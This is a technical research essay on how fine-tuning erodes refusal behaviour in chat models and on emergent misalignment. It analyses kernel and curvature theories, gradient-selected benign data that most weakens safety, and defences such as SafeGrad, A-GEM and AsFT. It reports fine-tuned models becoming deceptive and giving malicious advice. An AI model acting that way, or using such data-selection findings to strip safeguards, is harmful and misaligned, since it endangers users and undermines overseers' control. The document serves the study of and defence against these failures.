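The law can fail in a network with two weights, u and v. Suppose the refusal margin is m₀ + u − v², and the fine-tuning loss is −v − 2uv near the start, where u = v = 0. The margin is initially sensitive only to u, and the gradient of the loss is (0, −1), which is orthogonal to that sensitive direction. H g is (2, 0), which lies along the sensitive direction, so all three parts of the condition hold. Solving for the path gives u ≈ t² and v ≈ t. The drift in u matches the theory's prediction, but v² cancels its effect on the margin at order t². The margin therefore changes by only about −t⁴, and the safety loss grows as t⁸.

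The cancellation is possible because the margin's tangent features change as v moves. In a linearised model those features are fixed, so the margin would be m₀ + u, it would change by t², and the loss would grow as t⁴. More generally, a linearised model's outputs on safety prompts change linearly with the weights, so the troublesome error term becomes negligible and the fourth-power bound holds. For a real network, the bound also requires that the second derivatives of the safety outputs don't cancel the drift. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but the size of the loss in a real network doesn't depend on γ alone.

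Springer and colleagues do consider a sensitive subspace that rotates during training, and describe the effect as a minor correction. Their bound becomes (γ/2 − ρ)t², where ρ depends on how fast the subspace rotates. The correction is therefore of the same order as the drift itself, and the bound is useful only if γ is more than 2ρ. (The paper requires only that γ exceed ρ.)

A later abstract of the theory makes more modest claims. It was included, apparently by mistake, in a June 2026 listing of *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), which Springer co-wrote. The February abstract called alignment fragility an intrinsic property of gradient descent on curved surfaces. The later one describes the three conditions as sufficient for degradation and says that curvature can cause drift into sensitive regions, but it still presents the fourth-power onset as proved.

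### The path can bend while the kernel stays fixed

Springer and colleagues write that if the Fisher matrix were constant and the weight space flat, gradient descent would follow straight lines, and a path that began perpendicular to the sensitive subspace would stay perpendicular. This claim is false, and the reason is relevant to whether their mechanism needs feature learning. They don't address that question, so the answer here is an original analysis that combines their condition with a standard formula for the Hessian.

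The formula, which *Unraveling the Hessian* (2024) sets out, splits H into two parts. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the tangent features of the network's outputs on the fine-tuning data, and let L contain the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. Then

H = Jᵀ L J + Σ (∂loss/∂f_k) ∇²f_k

where the sum covers every output f_k on every training example. The first part, the Gauss–Newton term, uses only the tangent features. The second contains the second derivatives of the network, and is the only part of the Hessian that reflects how the tangent features change, as *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) points out.

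In a linearised model the second derivatives of the outputs are zero, so the second part vanishes and only the first remains. With squared error, for instance, L is the identity matrix and H is JᵀJ. The fine-tuning loss is therefore curved even though the model is linear in its weights and its tangent kernel is constant. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) proves that a model has a constant tangent kernel exactly when it is linear in its weights.

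Writing r for the residuals and K = J Jᵀ for the kernel on the training data, the gradient in a linearised model is −Jᵀr and

H g = −Jᵀ L K r

The kernel determines how fast each residual shrinks. Because the residuals shrink at different speeds, the mixture of tangent features in the gradient changes, and the path turns.

Suppose that two training examples have tangent features (1, 2) and (−1, 1), that both have a residual of 1, and that safety depends only on the first weight. The first step is proportional to the sum of the two vectors, (0, 3), so it leaves safety unchanged. But the first example's residual initially falls at a rate of 6 and the second's at a rate of 3. The second example therefore soon has more influence, and after a short time t the first weight has moved by about −1.5t². Once the model fits both examples, the weights have moved by (−1/3, 2/3). A refusal margin with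 tangent features (9, 0) would have fallen by 3 without any feature learning.

The Fisher matrix F doesn't have to change either. It would be constant throughout this example if the safety outputs used squared error. When the outputs are probabilities, F changes as the model becomes more or less certain of its refusals, even if the tangent features are fixed.

For the usual cross-entropy loss, the Gauss–Newton term equals the Fisher matrix of the fine-tuning data, by a general result stated in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026). In a linearised model, curvature coupling is therefore another form of kernel overlap, and depends on how far the Fisher matrix of the new task turns the gradient towards the sensitive directions of the old task.

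### Orthogonal on average

The example works because the two training examples affect the safety output in opposite ways, and their effects cancel in the first step. For a harmful request x with refusal margin m, the linearised model gives

change in m(x) ≈ t K(x, X) r − (t²/2) K(x, X) L K(X, X) r

Here K(x, X) contains the inner products of the margin's gradient with the tangent features of the training data X. When the average gradient is orthogonal to the margin's gradient, K(x, X) r is zero. This is only one equation, so many non-zero kernel entries can satisfy it together, as 9 and −9 do in the example.

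If the whole training tangent space is orthogonal, every entry of K(x, X) is zero. Both terms in the formula and all later terms are then zero, so the margin does not change during training, as is the case whenever the overlap matrix is zero. In a linearised model, curvature can therefore bend the path into a sensitive direction only if the training data overlapped with that direction from the start and the overlap cancelled in the average.

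A near-zero cosine between the average safety gradient and the average fine-tuning gradient, like the one measured for the defence SafeGrad, therefore doesn't show that the kernel account predicts no drift. Showing that would require checking the gradients of individual examples, and ideally of individual tokens.

Data selection raises the same issue. In one comparison, Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to the gradient of openly harmful training data. Fine-tuning on them led to harmful replies in 53% to 55% of tests, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Choosing dissimilar examples helped, but most of the damage remained. Curvature could explain the rest, but so could first-order effects that similarity to harmful data doesn't capture.

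Exact cancellation may also be uncommon for ordinary instruction data. Most training answers begin by complying, so they should tend to lower a refusal margin. If they do, the kernel predictions for refusal already include a substantial first-order fall, and the curvature term only modifies it.

If the training tangent space is orthogonal to the sensitive subspace, the Gauss–Newton term can't contribute to curvature coupling. Any bending towards safety directions must then come from the network's second derivatives, so the mechanism requires feature learning. One could test which part is responsible by computing H g and Jᵀ L J g separately and measuring how much of each lies in the sensitive subspace.

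The test needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector, which automatic differentiation can compute with roughly as much computation as a few gradients. Averaging gradients over a large dataset would take no more computation than a short training run. Springer and colleagues call the necessary curvature calculations computationally prohibitive, which is true of the full Hessian because it has a row and a column for every weight, but the test doesn't require the full Hessian.

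### Experiments on two small models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, once with LoRA and once updating all the weights. They called three of the datasets benign: SamSum, a dataset for summarising conversations, and random sets of 100 examples each from Alpaca and GSM8K. They called three others seemingly benign: 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected based on their gradients on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a set of risky financial advice, and a set of bad medical advice. The last dataset, Pure Bad, had 100 harmful requests with compliant answers.

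Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded each model's replies to 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the average scores.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | LLaMA, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
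| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LLaMA's score didn't rise after LoRA training on SamSum or GSM8K. The categories are also less distinct than their names suggest. Under LoRA, GSM8K damaged Qwen's safety more than the selected Alpaca examples did, and the "seemingly benign" category includes bad medical advice, which doesn't seem benign.

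To connect these results with the theory, they computed an Overlap Score from each matrix's weight change ΔW:

Overlap Score = (R ΔW)ᵀ F (R ΔW)

R flattens the matrix into a vector and randomly projects it to 4,096 numbers, which makes the calculation feasible. F is the Fisher matrix after the same projection, estimated from 100 safe replies. The expression is the quadratic formula for the safety loss without the factor of one half.

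When all weights were trained, the scores for the advice datasets were similar to those for Pure Bad, and the scores for the benign datasets were substantially lower. This supports the claim that movement in sensitive directions reduces safety. The claim doesn't fit every result, since GSM8K was among the low-overlap datasets but raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42.

The Fisher-based score didn't clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection added too much noise or that Alpaca is too diverse. This is a problem for the score because the selected examples did far more damage to LLaMA than random ones when all its weights were trained, with a harmfulness score of 3.70 against 1.76. The selection, by He and colleagues, used first-order gradients on a different model, so in this case a first-order method identified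 dangerous data that the Fisher-based score missed.

The score also did not track harmfulness under LoRA. Springer and colleagues propose that LoRA either adds new dominant directions to the weights, which make the original Fisher matrix a poorer guide, or makes second-order effects more important, but they tested neither explanation.

They describe the Overlap Score as a way to assess risk before deployment, but it can't assess a dataset before training, because ΔW comes from a completed run. It also isn't adjusted for the length of the weight change, so a dataset may score highly just because training on it moved the weights further.

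The evidence for low-rank sensitivity is also weaker than it looks. The largest eigenvalues of the estimated Fisher matrices were much larger than the rest, but a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the network. Guo and colleagues made a more informative comparison between 100 refusal examples and 100 science questions. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions, so safety does seem to depend on fewer directions than some other abilities.

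None of these experiments tests the distinctive parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues didn't measure whether the first gradient was nearly orthogonal to the sensitive subspace, how strongly curvature coupled the two, or how the safety loss grew over time. The growth of the loss would be fairly easy to check by recording the KL divergence on refusals after each early step and plotting it against the number of steps on logarithmic axes. A slope near 4 would favour the curvature account, while a slope near 2 would suggest ordinary first-order overlap.

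### Sharper safety after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured how the safety Fisher matrix changes, but not whether the change bends the path of the weights. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. They measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for each group of weights. The safety training lowered sharpness by a factor of about 100 in most layers. The Alpaca fine-tuning then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one set of weights in the last layer, while it continued to fall in the middle layers. For science questions, the sharpness of the same last-layer weights rose by a factor of only 1.2.

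Guo and colleagues interpret this rise in sharpness as a change in how the final layers turn the model's internal recognition of harm into a refusal. But sharpness can also rise while the tangent features stay fixed. They compute the Fisher matrix from the gradient of the log-probability of a set refusal. If refusing and complying were the only options, this gradient would be (1 − p)∇m, where p is the probability of refusing and m is the refusal margin, so with ∇m fixed, sharpness would be proportional to (1 − p)². As the margin falls from 6 to 3, the model still nearly always refuses, but (1 − p)² grows more than 360-fold. The earlier reduction in sharpness has a similar explanation, because the test refusals came from the safety training data, which the model had learned to predict.

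This effect alone would multiply the sharpness of every layer equally, so it can't explain why the last layer became sharper while the middle layers became flatter. A language model has many outputs, and the balance among their residuals could have shifted in a way that raised the last layer's sharpness relative to the others. The tangent features may also have changed. Dividing out the residuals and comparing the tangent features directly would help distinguish these explanations.

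Guo and colleagues also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), a training method that seeks flatter regions of the loss. This is the closest experiment here to a direct test of curvature. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ASAM lowered the rate of harmful replies from 75% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 64% to 33% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 5,000 examples, it made little difference to either model. The models trained with ASAM on 100 examples also kept more of their general knowledge, so the method may have preserved refusals by changing the models less overall.

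LoRA preserved refusals much better at that scale, with Llama giving harmful replies 2% of the time and Qwen 5%. Since LoRA doesn't deliberately seek flat regions, its advantage is weak evidence for or against the curvature explanation. The advantage also faded for Llama, which gave harmful replies 45% of the time after LoRA training on 5,000 examples.

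## Sudden and broad safety failures

A chat model can stop refusing harmful requests within a few dozen training steps, and training on one narrow subject can make it misbehave on many others. Both failures can happen without any change in the model's features. A model with a fixed kernel can fail suddenly because small changes in the refusal margin affect its behaviour most when the margin is near zero. It can fail broadly if the training examples share tangent features with many other inputs.

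### How a steady decline becomes a collapse

Suppose that refusing and complying are the only options, so that

chance of refusing = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

If the margin for a harmful request starts at 4 and falls by 0.02 a step, the chance of refusing changes as follows.

| Step | Refusal margin | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 100 | 2 | 88% |
| 200 | 0 | 50% |
| 300 | −2 | 12% |

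The margin falls at a constant rate, but the chance of refusing falls about 14 times as fast at step 200 as at the start. Someone who tested only the model's replies would see little change at first and then a collapse in refusals.

If the model always picks its most likely opening, each request flips from refusal to compliance at a single step. How quickly the share of refused requests falls then depends on how much their margins differ. If the margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and all fall by 0.02 a step, compliance rises from 2% to 98% in about 100 steps. With a standard deviation of 2, the same rise takes about 400 steps. A sudden collapse may therefore show only that the test requests had similar margins.

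### Smooth margins and erratic collapses

In a small exploratory experiment from August 2026, an independent researcher tracked the margin directly. The researcher taught a toy transformer an ordinary task and a refusal behaviour, then trained it on an unrelated task. In three nearly identical runs, the refusal margin declined smoothly from about 10, halving every 40 to 150 steps, but the refusals disappeared at steps 210, 300 and 2,000.

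A margin that keeps halving falls more and more slowly as it nears zero, which could explain why the collapse times varied so much. If it starts at 10 and halves every 100 steps, it takes 12 steps to fall by 0.1 from 1.25, but 56 steps to fall by 0.1 from 0.31. Small differences between runs can therefore shift the time of collapse a lot. A fixed kernel can produce this kind of decline, since under squared error the drift slows exponentially as the model fits its new data.

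The final margins of 1.04, 0.81 and −6.43 are harder to explain, because the runs supposedly differed only by numerical noise. In a linearised model, the usual losses are convex, so small steps of plain gradient descent on the same batches never push two runs further apart. A gap of about 7 would therefore suggest that the features changed, unless the batches differed or the optimiser amplified the noise. This is weak evidence either way, because it comes from three runs of a toy model and the researcher noticed the pattern only afterwards.

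Cao and colleagues found something similar in full-sized chat models. They measured the gap between their frozen probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests just before the answer began. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, this gap had fallen to a median of 50% of its original size after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 45%. Harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points. The internal change therefore came well before most of the change in behaviour, as expected if behaviour depends on a threshold.

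But the probe's separation differs from the refusal margin, and its decline doesn't show whether the kernel changed. Just before the answer, the models' hidden states moved by a median of 0.84 times the distance between the average harmful and harmless states, even in runs that kept their refusals. Whether this is a large change depends on how that distance compares with the length of the states. If the distance were a tenth of their length, the move would turn a state by less than 5 degrees.

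### A jump that needs feature learning

Some sudden changes require the kernel to change. One example is a model with two weights and the output f = ab, trained to output 1. Its tangent features are (b, a), so its kernel is a² + b². If a starts at 0.01 and b at 0, the kernel starts at only 0.0001 and learning is very slow. As the weights grow, the kernel grows too, which makes the weights grow faster.

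With squared error and very small steps, the output rises from 0.004 at time 2.5 to 0.07 at time 4, 0.5 at time 5.3 and 0.97 at time 7. By the end of training, the kernel has grown 20,000-fold. The linearised model, whose kernel stays at 0.0001, reaches only 0.0007 by time 7.

Here the output itself changes suddenly, rather than a probability calculated from it. A refusal margin that stayed flat and then fell sharply would be better evidence of feature learning than a sudden change in replies. It still wouldn't be proof, because the margin can also start flat under a fixed kernel if the training examples' effects on it initially cancel, as in the curvature account of safety loss.

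### Did the output layers stop routing harm to refusal?

Guo and colleagues argue that the mechanism changes so that the final layers no longer turn recognition of harm into refusal. They tested this in two ways, in addition to measuring sharpness, which can rise under a fixed kernel.

They first applied the model's output layer to its hidden states at every depth, which shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. In the safety-trained model, the scores of refusal words rose through the late layers and overtook those of compliant words. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the scores of refusal words still rose, but those of compliant words rose earlier and higher.

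A fixed kernel could easily produce this, because training on direct answers mainly raises the scores of compliant openings. Those scores can overtake the refusal scores even if the refusal scores stay almost the same.

Guo and colleagues then replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state at the start of its reply with the safety-trained model's state for the same request. Doing this at the final layer restored 96.9% of the original refusal margin, and they conclude that the final layer is the dominant cause of the change in behaviour. But the state after the final layer contains the effects of every earlier layer, and only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after it. Replacing it was therefore bound to restore nearly the whole margin, whichever layers caused the change.

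Other evidence suggests that the change starts in earlier layers. In five of Cao and colleagues' eight models, the probe's separation had diverged by halfway through the layers between runs that kept their refusals and runs that lost them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) suggests that weight changes alone may not show where the failure occurs. When the dose of fine-tuning data rose from 50 to 100, the weight changes extended into deeper layers in all four models, but the depth at which refusals recovered stayed the same.

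After Guo and colleagues' models were fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful replies back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. This shows that the models hadn't lost everything they needed to refuse, but it doesn't show that their features had changed. Recovery should also be fast with a fixed kernel, because a refusal example has a large residual once a model has stopped refusing, and harmful requests probably overlap strongly with one another.

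In a version of the model trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer some replies over others, the rate of harmful replies rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and was 67.9% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues compare this to a phase transition. A fixed kernel could also produce a rapid rise and a plateau, because once the model has learned to open with a direct answer, further examples do little to strengthen that tendency.

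### Losing refusals and acquiring misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it deceptive and lead it to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

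An emergently misaligned model may give a harmful answer to an innocent question, whereas a model with eroded refusals helps a user who asks for something harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment and safety erosion as related but distinct failures, but *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains emergent misalignment as an erosion of earlier alignment.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on risky financial advice, and measured it by asking eight harmless questions 50 times each. They saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and concluded that emergent misalignment leaves responses to harmful questions largely unaffected. This suggests that emergent misalignment is not only erosion, since one would expect erosion to weaken refusals too.

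Another test is to compare the misaligned model with the model before any safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) did this question by question. The two models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3, and their typical scores usually differed too. The earlier model seems to influence the new behaviour somewhat, but the misaligned model has not simply reverted to it.

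The kernel formula applies to both failures, because drift includes gaining behaviour as well as losing it. The two failures differ in their training signal. Harmless instructions push a model towards direct answers, while insecure code also pushes it towards harmful content. For emergent misalignment, the relevant margin is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of a normal one. If the probability of the misaligned answer rises from one in a million to 20%, this margin rises by about 12. Such a large change is compatible with lazy training, which doesn't limit how far outputs can move.

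A fixed kernel could also explain Betley and colleagues' educational control. Tangent features depend on the request as well as the answer, so the same insecure code can have different effects in different contexts. The educational request might also make insecure code more likely before fine-tuning, which would reduce its residual. One could test this explanation by computing the predicted drift for both versions of the data from the original model's gradients and checking whether only the version without the educational request is predicted to raise the misaligned margin.

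### The rank-1 transition

According to Rao and colleagues, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, whose two trainable matrices are each a single vector. Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, and the path of the adapter's weights changed direction near this transition.

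To measure the turn, they compared each adapter vector v at step t with its values five steps before and after:

turning score = cosine between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t)

A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1.

Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the turn but didn't find it to be a reliable sign of misalignment. They saw a spike at about step 200 in their first round of training, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misalignment and didn't reappear in later rounds. The turning score rose and fell throughout training, whether the data were harmful or safe. Their comparison is imperfect because the misalignment scores they cite seem to come from runs with a larger adapter, but the turn still doesn't seem reliable enough to serve as a warning.

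A fixed kernel could produce the turn in only one of the adapter's two factors, the one that starts at zero. This factor has a gradient at the start of training, and its path can turn even in a linearised model because the residuals shrink at different speeds. The other factor starts at random values and has no gradient at first, so it never moves in a linearised model.

Rao and colleagues saw waves in the turning scores of both factors, so their adapter must have left its initial linearisation. This is less significant than it sounds, because the adapter's kernel can change even if the network's tangent features with respect to its full weight matrices stay fixed. The kernel can change because the adapter's effect is a product of its two factors, as in the example with f = ab. Such a departure is almost automatic with Adam, which can turn even a very small gradient into a step of normal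 size.

A large jump like the one in the example is also unlikely if the random factor *a* starts at a reasonable size. If *a* starts at 1 instead of 0.01, the kernel only slightly more than doubles, and the output rises fastest at the beginning.

The way researchers score misalignment can also make a gradual change look sharp. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if a grading model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In most of the cases that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues examined, misalignment rose gradually as the training loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, but none produced a model that learned the advice equally well while misbehaving much less elsewhere.

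### Predicting which questions go wrong

If broad misbehaviour comes from similarities that the model already has, measurements of the original model should help predict where it will occur. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They recorded each prompt's activations in the original model and measured their distance from the average activations of the training prompts. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

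This is close to what the kernel formula would predict. If only the output layer trains and every example has the same residual, the drift on a prompt with hidden state h is proportional to

h · (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) = n × h · (average training state)

The drift therefore depends on how well the prompt matches the average training example. But Li and colleagues used activations from the middle of the network and cosine similarity instead of an inner product, and they did not measure gradients or residuals. Their correlation is also probably higher than it would be for individual prompts, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer.

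Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the original models' activations to predict scores for individual questions. Their predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment after fine-tuning, which is substantial. Some of the remaining variation must depend on the training data, which their predictor didn't include.

The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The rewritten data produced about half as much misalignment as the original on average. This result counts against the idea that a model simply learns to be malicious from malicious content. It fits the kernel account well, since format affects tangent features, but it also fits many other accounts of generalisation.

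A fixed kernel could produce broad emergent misalignment through existing gradient overlap between the fine-tuning examples and unrelated prompts, so the breadth is not good evidence that features change during fine-tuning. Testing this explanation would again require comparing the fine-tuned model with a linearised one.

### Does safety break more easily than other abilities?

Models seem to forget safety training more easily than ordinary tasks, which may be another sign of a special mechanism. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on pairs of one capability task and one safety task, in both orders, with 2,261 examples of each task.

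The capability tasks were ARC, a set of school science questions, and CQA and CQA2, two sets of common-sense questions. The safety tasks were ToxiGenQA, in which the model judges whether a statement is toxic; BBQ, which tests for social bias; and SaFeRDialogues, which is used to train models to respond gracefully to criticism. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on whichever task it learned first.

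| Pair | Capability task first | Safety task first |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, ToxiGenQA | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC, BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC, SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CQA, ToxiGenQA | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| CQA, BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CQA, SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CQA2, ToxiGenQA | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CQA2, BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| CQA2, SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

The model forgot the safety task more than the other task in all nine pairs. The kernel formula allows this, because forgetting can depend on which task comes first. If safety tasks have longer tangent features, the model will forget them more.

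Ung and colleagues' explanation is closely related. They measured the sharpness of the loss (the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian) after the first task, and found that sharpness explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting across the six tasks. ToxiGenQA and BBQ had much sharper losses than the others. In a linearised model with squared error, this eigenvalue is the square of the largest singular value of the old task's tangent features, so it is one of the factors in Doan and colleagues' upper bound on forgetting. Six tasks are too few to establish the relationship, but its direction is what we would expect from a fixed kernel.

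Part of the asymmetry also arises because the model had less accuracy to lose on CQA2 than on ToxiGenQA. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The model reached 61% on CQA2 and 91% on ToxiGenQA, so it could lose only 11 points on CQA2 before it was guessing, compared with 41 on ToxiGenQA. When it learned one of these tasks after the other, it lost 9.3 points on CQA2 and 38.1 on ToxiGenQA, but as shares of its advantage over guessing, these losses were much closer, at 84% and 92%. This can't explain the results for ARC and BBQ, where the model lost very little of its advantage on ARC and most of it on BBQ.

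These experiments also provide little evidence about refusals. Ung and colleagues used a model without chat training so that refusals wouldn't interfere, and their safety tasks mostly test classification and question answering.

Guo and colleagues compared refusals with another ability more directly. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% accuracy, while versions with extra safety training went from giving no harmful replies to giving them 60% to 86% of the time. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large.

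The training data could explain why fine-tuning on Alpaca affects refusals more than answers to science questions, without a special mechanism for safety. Nearly every Alpaca example trains the model to answer directly, so the examples' effects on the refusal margin add up. Their effects on the margin between two possible answers to a science question have no common direction and should partly cancel. Estimating the effects on both kinds of margin from the original model's gradients would test this explanation.

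## Whether blocking overlapping updates preserves refusals

If first-order overlap causes the loss of refusals, removing the overlapping part of each update should prevent it. This should also make the new task harder to learn, more so where the overlap is larger. Several defences do roughly this, so their results can test the kernel account. Blocking updates that conflict with safety does preserve most refusals, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. But most of these methods also add safety training or restrain the weights in general, and they could work even if the tangent features changed during fine-tuning.

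### Removing the conflicting part of each step

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed a method called SafeGrad. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss on the customer's task and the gradient of a safety loss on harmful requests. If the inner product of the two is negative, lowering the task loss would raise the safety loss. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part of the task gradient and adds the safety gradient:

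g′ = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

combined gradient = g′ + ρ g_safe

If there is no conflict, g′ is simply g_task. The weight ρ is 1 by default.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned chat versions of Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA. Each run used 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews from SST-2, plus some harmful requests with compliant answers. The defences could also use 100 safety examples. SafeInstr mixes these into the training data, and Lisa alternates between the two datasets. BESA attaches a secret trigger to the safety examples and later to users' prompts. PTST leaves out the safety system prompt during training and restores it afterwards. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests to which Gemma gave unsafe replies.

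| Method | Unsafe, 5% harmful data | Unsafe, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 44.5 | 94.1 |
| BESA | 5.0 | 22.5 | 93.6 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

Across the three models, SafeGrad cut unsafe replies from 49.3% to 4.2% on average, while accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.4%.

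The kernel account would predict little loss in task performance, because the gradients overlapped only slightly. Their cosine was −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Even at −0.16, the projection removes only 2.6% of the task gradient's squared length.

The projection doesn't account for all of SafeGrad's improvement, though. With 20% harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning led to 54.1% unsafe replies and SafeInstr to 32.7%. A version of SafeGrad that trains on fixed refusals led to 11.7%. The standard version uses the same projection rule but penalises the KL divergence from the original model's replies instead, and it led to 4.4%. SafeGrad also uses a batch of safety examples at every step, whereas they make up only about a tenth of SafeInstr's data. Yi and colleagues didn't report a version that adds the safety gradient without projecting, which would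 show how much the projection contributes.

### Harmless data

Yi and colleagues report a cosine of 0.02 for entirely harmless data. This is positive, so an average step wouldn't trigger the projection. Their main comparison starts at 5% harmful data, so it doesn't test whether SafeGrad prevents the damage that harmless data can cause.

The cosine is also hard to interpret. The gradient of the KL divergence from the original model is zero at the starting weights, so the reported cosine must come from a different safety loss or from later in training.

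Kim and colleagues came closer to the needed test by fine-tuning three chat models on the harmless Dolly instructions with A-GEM. This method projects the task gradient when it conflicts with the average gradient on stored examples but, unlike SafeGrad, doesn't add a safety gradient. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of unsafe replies on AdvBench, followed by the percentage of a separate set of harmless prompts that the model answered.

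| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0, 80.5 | 63.5, 88.6 | 49.0, 82.9 |
| Tuned settings | 4.6, 74.8 | 13.3, 80.0 | 18.3, 77.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.6, 67.6 | 2.5, 78.6 | 4.6, 76.7 |
| Weight averaging | 2.5, 80.0 | 3.1, 87.6 | 1.5, 78.6 |

A-GEM prevented nearly all the damage on AdvBench. Llama scored 3.81 on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following marked out of 10, after fine-tuning with A-GEM, compared with 4.46 after ordinary fine-tuning. An ℓ2 penalty on the weights gave the same score but left 14.4% of replies unsafe. On Alpaca, the two methods again had similar MT-Bench scores, but 2.3% of replies were unsafe with A-GEM and 18.5% with the penalty. This is good evidence that the direction of the updates matters, and the strongest support for first-order overlap among these experiments.

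However, A-GEM can also make a model more cautious. It blocks steps that would weaken refusals but allows steps that strengthen them. Suppose one batch would lower the average refusal margin by 0.1 and the next would raise it by 0.1. Ordinary training would leave the margin unchanged, whereas A-GEM would raise it by 0.1. This could explain why models trained with A-GEM answered fewer harmless prompts. Removing the overlap from every step, whatever its sign, would be a cleaner test.

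Making an update perpendicular to the average safety gradient doesn't protect every request, because refusals can become firmer for some requests and weaker for others while the average stays the same. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) makes a similar objection to fine-tuning methods that control only the average safety loss. SafeGrad and A-GEM also both passed their gradients to AdamW, a version of Adam. Its rescaling may mean that the final step is no longer perpendicular to the safety gradient.

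### Penalising movement away from an alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, restrict the total weight change instead of individual steps. They subtract a base model's weights from those of its chat version and call the difference the alignment direction. If C is the projection onto this direction and ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, they minimise

task loss + λ ‖(I − C) ΔW‖²

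Movement along the alignment direction is free, and all other movement incurs a penalty.

AsFT reduced unsafe replies from an average of 43.1% to 7.6% across Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B when they were fine-tuned on news classification data with 10% harmful examples. Average accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.8%. The closest baseline on safety was Safe LoRA, which projects the LoRA weights after training. It had 12.2% unsafe replies and 84.8% accuracy. SafeInstr, BESA and two versions of Lisa had between 12.6% and 29.0% unsafe replies.

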